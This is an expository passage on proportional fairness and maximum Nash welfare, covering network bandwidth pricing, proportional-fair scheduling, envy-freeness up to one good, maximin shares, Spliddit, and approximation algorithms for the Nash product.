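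Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that other fair arbitration schemes exist and that the solution depends on the starting point. Nine years later, Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks*, put this dependence to use. They showed that Kelly's allocation is a Nash bargaining solution in which each user's utility is their rate and the disagreement point is zero. If the network guarantees user i a minimum rate mᵢ, that rate becomes the disagreement point, and the solution maximises

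(x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂) ⋯ (xₙ − mₙ)

Each user then gets the guaranteed minimum plus 1/λ, up to the highest rate the user can use. Here λ is again the total price of the user's route.

Suppose the long flow has a guarantee of 0.4 and the short flows have none. The product (x − 0.4)(1 − x)² is largest at x = 0.6, so the long flow gets 0.6 and each short flow gets 0.4. The price of each link rises to 2.5, and the long flow receives its guarantee plus 1/(2.5 + 2.5), or 0.4 + 0.2. If the guarantee were only a lower limit, the long flow would get exactly 0.4, because it would get 1/3 without the guarantee, and each short flow would get 0.6.

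A guaranteed minimum raises the long flow's rate even when it is below what the flow would get anyway. With a minimum of 0.1, the flow gets 0.4 instead of 1/3. Users therefore gain by asking for high guarantees, just as a person gains under the Nash product by raising the zero point of their own utility. Yaïche and colleagues' pricing scheme includes a fixed fee for the guarantee, which can discourage such requests if the fee is high enough.

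They use budgets as bargaining weights to divide capacity beyond the guarantees. A user willing to pay twice as much as another user of the same congested links gets twice as much extra capacity, unless that would exceed the user's maximum rate. Nobody pays more than their stated budget, and a user whose links are idle pays nothing for the extra capacity.

Yaïche and colleagues measured utility by rates because an operator can observe rates but has only a rough idea of what users want. This measure counts an increase from 1 to 2 megabits per second the same as one from 9 to 10, even for a user whose video call needs 2 and gains nothing from more. Nash's axioms therefore support the rule as a fair way to divide rates, but the benefits users get from those rates may not be fairly divided.

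### Scheduling in mobile networks

In a mobile network, the scarce resource is a base station's transmission time, and the rate a phone can receive changes from moment to moment as its signal varies. *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas* (Viswanath, Tse and Laroia, 2002) explains how a station can benefit from these changes by transmitting to each phone when its signal is near its peak. The benefit grows as the signals vary more. But a station that always picks the phone with the fastest connection will neglect those with weak signals.

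The proportional-fair scheduler compares each phone with its own past. For each slot, which lasts around a millisecond, the station calculates the ratio

Rᵢ/Tᵢ

where Rᵢ is the rate phone i could receive now and Tᵢ is a running average of the rate it has received. The phone with the highest ratio gets the slot. Afterwards the station shrinks every average by a small fraction ε and adds εRᵢ to the average of the phone that got the slot. The shrinking lowers the sum of the logarithms by the same amount whichever phone gets the slot, and the addition raises it by about εRᵢ/Tᵢ. Each choice is therefore the one that raises the sum of logarithms the most at that moment. *Asymptotic Properties of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms*, a paper on the scheduler of an early mobile data system, published in 2003, shows that as ε approaches zero, the averages converge to the point with the highest sum,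 provided the statistics of the signals stay the same.

Suppose one phone can receive either 4 or 2 megabits per second in any time slot, with equal probability, and a second phone farther away can receive either 2 or 1, independently of the first. If they take turns, they average 1.5 and 0.75 megabits per second. When only one phone can receive at its higher rate, the proportional-fair scheduler serves that phone, and otherwise it serves each equally often. The averages rise to 1.75 and 0.875, a gain of one sixth for each phone.

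Each phone in this example gets half the slots, but the second gets only half as much data. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on rate control in 5G networks, likewise assumes that the scheduler gives users equal shares of the radio resource in the long run. People at the edge of a cell therefore get slower service, though equal rates would require the station to give them more of the slots. The equal shares depend on users' signals varying in similar ways. If one phone's signal swings widely and another's is steady, the scheduler may divide the slots unequally.

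The ratio doesn't depend on how much data is waiting. *Instability of the Proportional Fair Scheduling Algorithm for HDR* (2004) finds that the scheduler can let a queue grow without bound even when another scheduler could keep every queue bounded. The optimality result covers long-run rates when there is always data to send, so it doesn't rule out a growing queue when data arrives over time.

The running average is another weak point, because a device whose average stays low keeps its high priority. In *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026) simulated a cell with four users and found that a misbehaving device could exploit this to take about 95 percent of the slots. The other users typically had gaps of around 50 milliseconds between transmissions. A scheduler that served users in turn never gave the device more than a quarter of the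 slots.

Barker and colleagues describe proportional-fair scheduling as still common in cellular networks, although industry standards don't prescribe a scheduler. *Blockchain-based Proportional Fair Scheduling for Multi-Operator O-RAN* (2026) starts from Kelly's condition for a network with one operator and adapts the scheduler to radio networks with several.

Jobs in a computing cluster similarly compete for the same processors, but cluster schedulers don't always use the logarithm. *OAK* (2026) describes a scheduler for machine-learning jobs that scores each job by the square root of its useful output, adjusted for time lost to restarts. Doubling a job's output multiplies its score by about 1.41, so doubling a large job's output raises the total score more than doubling a small job's. With the logarithm, both would raise the total by the same amount. The square root also protects less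 against starvation, because a job that gets nothing scores 0, whereas its logarithmic score would fall without limit. The scheduler compensates by multiplying the scores of jobs that have waited a long time.

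## What the product guarantees for indivisible goods

When goods cannot be split, an envy-free division may not exist. If two sisters inherit only a piano and both want it, whoever goes without will envy the other. Giving them equal budgets doesn't help, because no price leads exactly one of them to buy it. If each has a budget of 1, both will try to buy the piano at a price of 1 or less, and neither can at a higher price.

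One can still list every way of handing out the items and choose the one with the largest product of utilities, where receiving nothing has utility zero. This is the maximum Nash welfare (MNW) rule. Its fairness no longer follows from a market equilibrium, so it needs a separate defence. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) gives one for additive utilities.

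### Envy up to one good

A division is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if, whenever one person envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. The removal is hypothetical and only measures how large the envy is. Giving the piano to either sister passes this test, because removing it would end the other sister's envy.

EF1 alone is easy to achieve by having people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. A later picker may envy an earlier one, but removing the earlier picker's first item ends the envy, because the later picker makes each pick before the earlier picker's next one.

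Taking turns can be wasteful, however. Suppose Ruth values a painting at 4 and each of three vases at 3, while Sam values the painting at 10 and each vase at 2. Ruth picks first and takes the painting. She ends up with the painting and one vase, worth 7 to her, and Sam gets two vases, worth 4 to him. If Ruth traded the painting for Sam's two vases, her share would be worth 9 to her and his would be worth 10 to him.

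The two most familiar ways of ranking outcomes avoid such waste but fail EF1. Suppose Ruth values each of two rugs at 5 and a lamp at 0, while Sam values each rug at 4 and the lamp at 2. The sum is highest, at 12, when Ruth gets both rugs and Sam gets the lamp. Sam would then envy Ruth even if she had just one rug. The product is 20 for this division and 30 if each gets a rug and Sam also gets the lamp.

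Maximising the lowest utility fails when a third person, Theo, joins them. Ruth wants only a clock, which she values at 30. Sam values the clock at 20 and each of two chairs at 5. Theo values each chair at 12 and a mirror at 6. Ruth must get the clock, and the lowest utility is then highest when Sam gets both chairs and Theo gets the mirror. Theo would envy Sam even if Sam had only one of the chairs. The product is larger if Sam and Theo get a chair each and Theo keeps the mirror.

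Another approach is to divide the goods as if one could cut them, then give each split item to one of the people who would have received part of it. Caragiannis and colleagues found an example with three people and 31 items where only one item is split, yet the result violates EF1 whoever receives it. The division of whole items with the largest product also gives nine of the other 30 items to a different person than this approach does.

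### Why the product passes the test

If a division has the largest product and everyone's utility is positive, then any envy Sam feels toward Ruth would end if some single item were removed from her bundle. Otherwise, moving one of Ruth's items to Sam would raise the product.

1. Find the item. For each item in Ruth's bundle, let p be the share of the bundle's value that it makes up for Ruth, and q the share for Sam. Ruth's shares add up to 1, and so do Sam's, so for some item that Sam values, p is no larger than q. The item with the lowest ratio of Ruth's value to Sam's always qualifies.

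2. Give this item to Sam. Ruth's utility falls to 1 − p of what it was.

3. Work out Sam's gain. If Sam values Ruth's whole bundle at V, the item is worth qV to him. He would envy Ruth even without it, so his own utility was below (1 − q)V. Adding the item therefore multiplies his utility by more than 1 + q/(1 − q), which equals 1/(1 − q).

4. Combine the two changes. The product has grown by a factor of more than (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is at least 1.

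In the rug example, Ruth and Sam each value one rug at half of Ruth's bundle. Moving one to Sam halves Ruth's utility from 10 to 5 but triples Sam's from 2 to 6.

The division is also Pareto optimal, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the product.

Sometimes not everyone can get something they value, for instance when three people share two items. Every division then has a product of zero, including one that gives both items to the same person. The MNW rule therefore first finds the largest group of people who can all have positive utility at once, then maximises the product within that group. The others get nothing, but they pass the test too. Suppose Theo is left out and would still envy Ruth after any one item was removed from her bundle. If we set aside one item that Ruth values, Theo must value something else in her bundle, and giving it to him would leave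 both with positive utility. The group could then have been larger, which contradicts the first step.

The theorem also covers mixtures of divisible and indivisible goods. One can treat a divisible good as many tiny items, so removing one of them makes almost no difference. If all the goods are divisible, EF1 therefore becomes full envy-freeness, as in the market with equal budgets.

### The maximin share

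EF1 guarantees little when one item is worth more than all the others combined. Suppose two brothers inherit a house and ten chairs, and both value the house at 900 and each chair at 10. If one brother gets the house and five chairs, the division is EF1 because removing the house would end the other's envy. It is also Pareto optimal because the brothers value everything alike, but one gets 950 and the other gets 50. The product rule gives all ten chairs to the brother without the house, because 900 × 100 is larger than 950 × 50.

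A person's maximin share is the most value they could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into n bundles, one for each of the n people, and taking the bundle they value least. Each brother's maximin share is 100, the value of the ten chairs. The first division gives one brother half of his maximin share, while the product rule gives both brothers at least their maximin share.

Some problems have no division that gives everyone their full maximin share. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the MNW rule always gives each person at least the fraction

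2/(1 + √(4n − 3))

of it. This is about 62 percent for two people, 50 percent for three and 33 percent for seven. A division that is merely EF1 and Pareto optimal guarantees only 1/n.

No higher fraction holds for the product in general. Suppose Ruth values a clock at 10, each of two pianos at 19 and each of two lamps at 4. Sam wants only the first piano and the first lamp, which he values at 2 and 1. Theo wants only the second piano and the second lamp, which he also values at 2 and 1. Ruth could sort the items into three bundles worth 19, 19 and 18 to her, so her maximin share is 18. But the product is largest, at 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, when she gets only the clock. Giving her Sam's piano would raise her utility to 29 but cut his from 3 to 1, for a product of 87. Ruth gets 56 percent of her share, and adjusting the numbers can bring this as close to 50 percent as one likes. Rules designed around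 the maximin share do better in large groups. Lin, Wu and Zhou report in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (2025) that recent research has raised the achievable fraction to 7/9 for any number of people.

### Five equal items on Spliddit

Spliddit is a free website, launched in 2014, where people divide goods by each distributing 1,000 points among the goods according to how much they value them. It originally looked for an envy-free division. If there was none, it tried to give each of the n people at least 1/n of their value for all the goods, and failing that, their maximin share. Among the divisions that met the best available standard, it chose one with the largest sum of everyone's values.

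In January 2016, a user who had to divide more than 30 pieces of furniture with his brothers tried Spliddit's demo with three people and five items, each worth 200 points to everyone. Spliddit gave three items to one person and one to each of the others, and he asked why. Any split of five items into three bundles leaves some bundle with at most one item, so each person's maximin share is only 200 points. Spliddit's division gave everyone at least that much, and its total value was the same as any other division's. The product of the numbers of items people receive is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 if two people get two items each and the third gets one, but 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 for Spliddit's division.

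Spliddit switched to the product rule in May 2016. Caragiannis and colleagues applied the rule to 1,281 divisions that Spliddit users had created, with 2 to 10 people and 3 to 93 goods. Everyone got their full maximin share in more than 95 percent of the divisions, and at least three quarters of it in the rest. These figures assume that users' points reflected how much they valued the goods, but they suggest that cases like Ruth's clock are rare in practice.

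According to the website of Procaccia, one of the paper's co-authors, Spliddit stopped working in 2022, but Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian later revived it. The new version has a better method for dividing chores. Ebadian, Peters and Shah (2021) note that the MNW rule has no natural equivalent for chores.

### Why other functions fail

Many procedures lead to divisions that are both EF1 and Pareto optimal, so the theorem does not distinguish the product from other methods. Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, considered rules that maximise a sum f(u₁) + ⋯ + f(uₙ) with the same increasing function f for everyone. The logarithm is the only smooth choice of f that always leads to an EF1 division when everyone can get something they value.

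If four identical items are each worth 100 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, EF1 requires that each person get two, as it would whatever the items were worth. But maximizing the sum of the square roots of their utilities would give Ruth everything, because the sum is then 20, compared with 15.6 for the equal division. Suksompong's proof uses slightly altered versions of such problems to show that, to guarantee EF1, going from k items to k + 1 must add the same amount to welfare however much a person values each item. As in the earlier argument about changes of units, only the logarithm has this property.

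*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) removed the assumption that welfare is a sum and allowed any function of people's utilities that is continuous and strictly increasing when all the utilities are positive. Again, only the product and functions that rank outcomes the same way always lead to EF1 divisions.

This left open whether another function might offer a weaker guarantee, such as always limiting envy to two items or ten. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that none does. Their weakest condition, proportionality up to k goods, requires that each of the n people would have at least 1/n of their value for all the goods if they received k more items of their choice. Even if k is 1,000, only the product always satisfies this condition.

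The proof uses identical items and a function F that measures welfare.

1. Choose any positive utilities x₁, …, xₙ. Take nL identical items, and let person i value each one at xᵢ/L. If everyone gets L items, their utilities are exactly x₁, …, xₙ.

2. Proportionality up to k goods requires that everyone get at least L − k items. When L is much larger than k, the utilities in the chosen division are therefore very close to x₁, …, xₙ.

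3. The rule could have handed out the items in any other way. If person i gets rᵢL items, their utility is rᵢxᵢ, and the numbers rᵢ add up to n. Since the rule chose a division close to x, continuity implies that F is at least as high at x as at any positive utilities y with

 y₁/x₁ + ⋯ + yₙ/xₙ = n

4. Raise one utility by a tiny percentage and lower another by the same percentage. The ratios still add up to n, so F cannot rise. A thousand such steps of 0.07 percent roughly double one utility and halve the other. With ever smaller steps this becomes exact, so doubling one and halving the other cannot raise F. Reversing the exchange cannot raise F either, so F must stay the same.

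5. The same holds for any factor, not just 2. Such exchanges can turn any set of positive utilities into any other with the same product, so F depends only on the product.

The equation in step 3 is the boundary of Kelly's condition for proportional fairness. Even a fairness requirement that allows an error of 1,000 items implies this condition, because the error becomes negligible when each person gets millions of items. For the same reason, another function might violate the requirement only in problems far larger than any real inheritance.

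The theorem also leaves room for procedures that don't maximise a function of utilities, such as taking turns.

### Rules for whole-number points

The example with Ruth and Sam's four items also depends on the two of them using unrelated scales. On Spliddit everyone has 1,000 points, so each would value every item at 250, and the square root rule would give them two items each. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) shows that the uniqueness result still holds with equal totals when there are three or more people, but that some other functions also guarantee EF1 when there are two.

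When all values are whole numbers, more rules guarantee EF1. One is to maximise harmonic welfare, which counts a utility of u as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/u and adds these numbers across people. Each number grows much like the logarithm of u, but a utility of zero counts as 0 instead of minus infinity.

The difference matters when giving everyone something greatly reduces total utility. Suppose ten people divide ten items. The first person values only item 1, at 10. Each of the others values the item with their own number at 1 and the item just before it at 9. The only way to give everyone something is to give each person the item with their own number, so the product rule does this. The first person then has a utility of 10, and the other nine have 1 each. If the second person gets nothing instead, seven people can have 9 each and two can have 10 each. Total utility rises from 19 to 83, and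 harmonic welfare from 11.9 to 25.7.

Someone who would let one person lose a single point for the sake of eight others has reason to prefer the harmonic rule. But the allocation it selects can depend on the scale of the points. Suppose Ruth values a clock at 1 and a radio at 0, while Sam values the clock at 3 and the radio at 1. Harmonic welfare is 2 if Ruth gets the clock and Sam gets the radio, and 2.08 if Sam gets both, so the rule gives him both. If Ruth and Sam both double their values, the totals become 3 and 2.72, and Ruth gets the clock. The product rule gives Ruth the clock in both cases.

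### Items that work together or replace each other

All these guarantees assume that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which two people divide four items and neither can use more than two. The first person values items A and B at 1 each and the others at 0. The second values A and B at 2.5 each and C and D at 1 each. The product is largest, at 2 × 2 = 4, when the first person gets A and B and the second gets C and D. If each person got one of A and B, the product would be at most 1 × 3.5 = 3.5. But under the division with the largest product, the second person would prefer A or B alone, worth 2.5, to C and D, worth 2 together.

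When an item's added value can only fall as a person gets more items, as here, maximizing the product guarantees a weaker condition. Each person values their own bundle at least as much as the gain they would get from adding the other's bundle to it, after some one item is removed from the other's bundle. In the example, adding A or B to C and D would gain the second person only 1.5, because one of the less valuable items would go unused.

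Caragiannis and colleagues prove that when items are worth more together, such as a pair of shoes, some problems have no division that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. No rule, including maximizing the product, can therefore guarantee both properties for such items.

### Misreporting

People can gain by lying about their values under the product rule, as they can with divisible goods. Suppose Ruth values a clock at 7 and a radio at 3, while Sam values them at 6 and 4. Ruth gets the clock, because 7 × 4 is larger than 3 × 6. If Sam claims to value the clock at 8 and the radio at 2, he gets the clock, because 3 × 8 is larger than 7 × 2.

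Caragiannis and colleagues don't see lying as a major problem on Spliddit, where users submit their points privately and probably know little about how the method works. Privacy helps less with siblings, who may know each other's tastes well. But choosing another rule wouldn't solve the problem. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, cites a result about the Pareto optimal rules under which nobody gains by lying. With additive values, the only such rule is to have people choose one after another, each taking everything they want from what is left. The result holds even if each item can have only three possible values.

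The conflict disappears when each person either likes an item or doesn't, and their utility is the number of items they get that they like. Halpern and colleagues break ties by giving the first person on a fixed list as much as possible, then the second, and so on, and they leave out items that nobody likes. Under this version of the MNW rule, no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. Pretending to like an item, for instance, can backfire because the rule counts that item toward the person's utility and may then give them fewer items they really like.

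In this setting the product also agrees with leximin, which puts the worst-off first. Both rules give every item that somebody likes to a person who likes it, and make the number of liked items each person gets as equal as possible. This can take a chain of transfers, such as Theo giving an item to Sam and Sam giving a different one to Ruth. Such an allocation maximizes the product exactly when no chain can take an item from one person and give one to somebody who has at least two fewer.

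Halpern and colleagues show how to choose at random among the divisions with the largest product so that, before the draw, nobody prefers another person's chances to their own. Every division that could be drawn is still EF1.

### Stronger tests of envy

EF1 lets one remove the most valuable item from the envied bundle. A stricter condition, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), requires the envy to end whichever item one removes. An allocation that maximizes the product can violate EFX by a wide margin. Suppose Ruth values a ring at 100, a watch at 0 and a pen at 5, while Sam values them at 1,000, 100 and 1. The product is largest when Ruth gets the ring and the pen and Sam gets the watch. Removing the ring from Ruth's bundle ends Sam's envy, but removing the pen does not, because he values the ring at 1,000 and his watch at only 100.

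Lin and colleagues show that the product does much better when every item has one of two values, such as 1 for ordinary items and 5 for special ones. They also test two variants of the maximin share. The pairwise share applies the maximin share to the combined bundles of any two people. The groupwise share applies it to every group, which makes it stricter than the other two. The table lists the fraction of each standard that the MNW rule guarantees.

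| Possible values of an item | EFX | Pairwise share | Groupwise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, the same for everyone, the larger a whole multiple of the smaller | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two values, the same for everyone | 1 | 6/7 | 2/3 |
| Two values, which may differ between people | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three or more values | No fixed fraction | 0.618 | 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) |

An example with ten items shows why the problem is harder when each person has two values for items but those values differ between people. Ruth values the first item at 10 and the others at 1. Sam values the first two items at 20 each and the others at 1. The product is largest when Sam gets the second item and Ruth gets everything else, for utilities of 20 and 18. Sam values Ruth's bundle at 28, or 27 after an ordinary item is removed, and his 20 is only 74 percent of that. With more ordinary items and larger values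 for the special ones, this fraction approaches two thirds. Leximin guarantees no fixed fraction of EFX or of either share, even when everyone has the same two values.

The gap with three or more values is partly due to how demanding EFX is. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) constructs a problem with three people, eight goods and non-additive values in which no division satisfies EFX. For additive values, mathematicians have proved that EFX divisions exist for up to three people, but the general question is open for four or more. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation and Two Compatible* (2026) lists some larger settled cases, including four people with at most nine goods, and any number of people with at most three different sets of values among them.

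## Computing the best division of indivisible goods

The guarantees of the MNW rule hold for the division with the largest product of utilities, so using the rule requires finding that division. This is easy with divisible goods, because the sum of logarithms has a single peak that can be reached through small improvements. Indivisible goods can't be shifted in small amounts, and a division that no single transfer or swap improves may still not be the best. There are also many divisions to consider, since ten people can share 30 items in 10^30 ways.

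The problem is hard even if everyone values the items alike, as *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) notes. With two such people, the utilities add up to a fixed total, so the product is largest when the two bundles are as close as possible in value. Finding the best division would therefore show whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum, which is an NP-hard problem. A fast method for it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

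### What an approximation factor promises

Researchers therefore look for fast methods that come close to the best division. A method has an approximation factor of α if, in every problem, the geometric mean of people's utilities is at least 1/α of the highest possible, so a factor of 1.445 guarantees at least 69.2 percent of the highest possible geometric mean.

The geometric mean makes results for different numbers of people comparable. With ten people, 69.2 percent of the best geometric mean corresponds to only 2.5 percent of the best product. The factor also does not determine how the loss is shared. Nine of the ten could get as much as in the best division while the tenth gets 2.5 percent as much.

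### Capping what people spend

An obvious approach is to solve the Eisenberg–Gale programme and round the result to whole items, though this can violate EF1. The divisible solution also gives an upper limit on the geometric mean that whole items can achieve, which helps to prove an approximation factor, but this limit can be far too high. László Végh's slides for ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, give an example in which ten people share ten items, and everyone values the same item at a million and the others at 1 each. The best geometric mean with whole items is the tenth root of a million, about 4, whereas dividing every item equally gives each person about 100,000.

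In 2015 Richard Cole and Vasilis Gkatzelis solved this problem by capping the spending on each item. Each buyer has a budget of 1, and together they may spend at most 1 on any item, even if this buys only part of it. In the example, the valuable item costs a million and the others cost 1 each, so the buyers together get only a millionth of the valuable item and spend the rest of their money on the other nine.

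The prices give a much better upper limit. If we rescale each person's utilities so that whatever they buy is worth its price to them, nobody values any item above its price, so no bundle is worth more than it costs. If k of the items cost more than 1, people spend k on those and n − k on the cheaper items, which cost n − k in total. The product of the bundles' prices is highest when k people get one expensive item each and the other n − k people share the cheap items, at 1 each. So no division has a product of utilities above the product of all prices greater than 1. In the example, this limit is a million, which equals the best product.

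Cole and Gkatzelis then gave each item to one of its buyers and proved a factor of 2e^(1/e), or about 2.89. In *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (2016), Cole, Devanur and colleagues showed that the same method achieves a factor of 2. They also found problems where the limit from the capped market exceeds the best geometric mean by a factor of almost e^(1/e), or about 1.445, so nobody can prove a factor below that by comparing a division with this limit alone.

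### Adjusting prices instead of rounding

Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017) achieved an approximation factor of 1.445 in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, using a method that never splits an item. The method prices every item and gives people only items that offer them the most utility per unit of money. It reassigns items and raises prices until each person's bundle costs at least as much as anyone else's would with its most expensive item removed.

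In the earlier problem, Ruth values each of two rugs at 5 and a lamp at 0, while Sam values each rug at 4 and the lamp at 2. The method first gives each item to whoever values it most, at a price equal to that value. Ruth gets both rugs, priced at 5 each, and Sam gets the lamp, priced at 2. Sam's bundle costs too little, since Ruth's would cost 5 even without one rug. Sam can't take a rug yet, because it would give him only 0.8 units of utility per unit of money, while the lamp gives him 1. Raising the lamp's price to 2.5 lowers its ratio to match the rug's, so Sam can now take a rug. Ruth's bundle then costs 5 and Sam's costs 7.5, or 2.5 without the rug, so the method stops. This division also has the largest product of utilities.

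The final division is EF1 because Sam's bundle gives him the most utility he could buy for what it costs. If Ruth's bundle without its most expensive item costs no more than his, he can't value her remaining items more than his own bundle. The division is also Pareto optimal, even compared with divisions that split items, for the same reason as in a market with equal budgets.

To find the factor, we rescale everyone's utilities as before, so that nobody values an item above its price. The best product is then at most what it would be if everyone valued each item at exactly its price. It remains to find how far the product of an EF1 division can fall below the best possible when everyone values the items alike.

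Suppose ten such people inherit six houses, worth a million each, and a hundred silver spoons, worth 1 each. Giving everyone ten spoons and six of them a house is EF1. Giving all the spoons to the four people without houses, 25 each, would multiply their utilities by 2.5 and hardly change the others' utilities, so the geometric mean would rise by a factor of about 2.5^(4/10), or 1.44. In general, if one person in x has no house, the factor is about x^(1/x), which is largest when x is e and about 63 percent of people have a house. Barman and colleagues proved that when everyone has the same values, the geometric mean of any EF1 division is within a factor of e^(1/e) of the maximum.

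When everyone values the items identically, a simpler method does much better. It hands out the items from most to least valuable, giving each to whoever has the least value so far. Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2018), in *Greedy Algorithms for Maximizing Nash Social Welfare*, proved that the result is within a factor of 1.061 of the maximum Nash welfare. In the example, the method gives the houses to six people and all the spoons to the other four.

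The price method is guaranteed to find an exactly EF1 and Pareto optimal division quickly only if the values are not too large, as with points on Spliddit. For arbitrary values, the fast version satisfies both conditions only approximately, though it keeps the factor of 1.445.

### A programme over whole bundles

In *A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations* (2024), Feng and Li reached essentially the same factor for people with unequal weights. They assign each person a probability of getting each whole bundle of items, and choose these probabilities to maximise the weighted sum of expected logarithms of utility. For each item, the probabilities that different people get it must add up to 1. The objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear programme.

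This removes the advantage of splitting a valuable item. In the earlier example, a tenth of the item worth a million would be worth 100,000 to each person, but a one-in-ten chance of it adds only a tenth of the logarithm of a million. The programme's best value is therefore the same as with whole items.

The probabilities may not form an actual division, so Feng and Li round them. For each person, they line up the items from most to least valuable, give each a length equal to the person's chance of getting it, and cut the line into groups of length 1. A random draw then gives the person one item from each group, except perhaps the last. This lowers the expected logarithm of each person's utility by at most 1/e, which again gives a factor of e^(1/e).

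The number of bundles doubles with each item added, so solving the programme takes special techniques. Feng, Hu and Li (2026), in *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling*, found a compact alternative that ordinary software can solve. It treats as indivisible only each person's most valuable items, up to a total of one item, and divides the rest so that it goes wherever utility is lowest. With equal weights, its upper limit equals that of Cole and Gkatzelis's capped market.

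Viswanathan's *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* (July 2026) improved on e^(1/e) for equal weights, the first progress in more than eight years. The proof starts from the observation that a person loses the full 1/e from rounding only in a situation like the one with the houses, where they have about a 63 percent chance of getting a large item and all their other items are worth far less.

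If many people are not in this situation, Feng and Li's rounding already does better than e^(1/e). If nearly everyone is in it but people disagree about which items are large, moving items to those who consider them large raises the product. If they mostly agree, Viswanathan hands out the large items first and then shifts small items towards people who got no large one, as in the better division of the spoons.

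Viswanathan estimates that the improvement lowers the factor by only about 10^−80, and doubts that refining the technique could bring the reduction above 0.001. The result matters because it shows that e^(1/e) is not a natural limit, and that the programme over bundles gives a tighter upper bound than the capped market.

### How close a fast method could get

In 2017 Euiwoong Lee proved that no fast method can guarantee a factor below 1.00008 unless P = NP. Jugal Garg, Martin Hoefer and Kurt Mehlhorn raised this bound to √(8/7), or about 1.069, under the same assumption. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) raised it to 1.076, but also assumes the unique games conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many clues, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture,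 it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some answer satisfies nearly all the clues from puzzles where every answer fails nearly all of them.

Viswanathan's argument uses problems with enough large items for two thirds of the people, along with many small items that each appeal to only four people. The small items should go to people without a large one. In some of these problems, one can assign the large items so that every small item still appeals to someone without a large one. In others, every assignment works about as badly as a random one. All four people who like a small item then have a large one with probability (2/3)⁴, or 16/81, so this fraction of the small items' value is wasted. The third of the people without a large item have only 65/81 as much to share, which lowers the geometric mean by a factor of (81/65)^(1/3), or 1.076. A fast method with a better factor could distinguish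 the two kinds of problem, and therefore the puzzles too.

A fast method may therefore be able to guarantee up to about 93 percent of the best geometric mean, but the best guarantee so far is 69.2 percent. In *Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations*, Bei, Feng and colleagues (2025) found problems with equal weights where the programme over bundles gives an upper limit 1.189 times the best geometric mean, so comparisons with that limit can't establish a guarantee above 84 percent.

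### Beyond additive utilities

Utilities are submodular if an item never adds more value to a bundle than to any part of that bundle. They are subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, which is a weaker condition. The table shows the best factors for fast methods and lower bounds on the factor any fast method can achieve. The bounds assume P ≠ NP, except for subadditive utilities, where the bound comes from the number of questions a method would have to ask people.

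| Utilities | Factor with equal weights | Factor with any weights | Lower bound with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Just under 1.445 | 1.445 | 1.069 |
| Submodular | 3.56 | 3.56 | 1.582 |
| Subadditive | A constant | Up to a constant times √n | 2 |
| Lexicographic | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.0004 |

*A constant-factor approximation algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with submodular valuations* (Li and Vondrák, 2021) gave an algorithm for submodular utilities with an approximation factor of 380. Bei and colleagues reduced this to 3.56, whether or not the agents have equal weights.

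Subadditive utilities are harder because the method must ask people not only what individual bundles are worth to them but also which bundle they would buy at given prices. Dobzinski, Li and others proved in *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023) that a method using both kinds of question can approximate the maximum Nash welfare to within a factor that doesn't grow with the number of people. The factor in their proof is 375,000, so the result is of theoretical interest only.

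Unequal weights make the subadditive case harder still. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, found a method whose factor is a constant times

(nw₁)^(w₁/2) · (nw₂)^(w₂/2) ⋯ (nwₙ)^(wₙ/2)

where the weights add up to 1. This expression equals 1 for equal weights. With 100 people, it is about 2.2 if one person has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, and about 9.5 if one person has 99 percent. They also proved that no method that asks a reasonable number of questions can do much better as the number of people grows. Chen and colleagues credit OpenAI's models with the main algorithmic ideas.

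### When each item outweighs all lesser ones

Preferences are lexicographic if each item is worth more to a person than all the items they rank below it combined. Utilities are still additive, but the person's ranking of items determines which of two bundles they prefer.

Dividing some of the goods first and then adding the rest can miss the best overall division, because the sizes of the gaps between values matter. Suppose Ruth values a painting at 1,000, a clock at 10 and a lamp at 9, while Sam values them at 1,000, 11 and 1. If they divide only the painting and the clock, the best division gives Ruth the painting and Sam the clock, for a product of 11,000 instead of 10,000. Adding the lamp then raises the product to at most 12,000. But if Sam gets the painting and Ruth gets the other two items, the product is 19,000.

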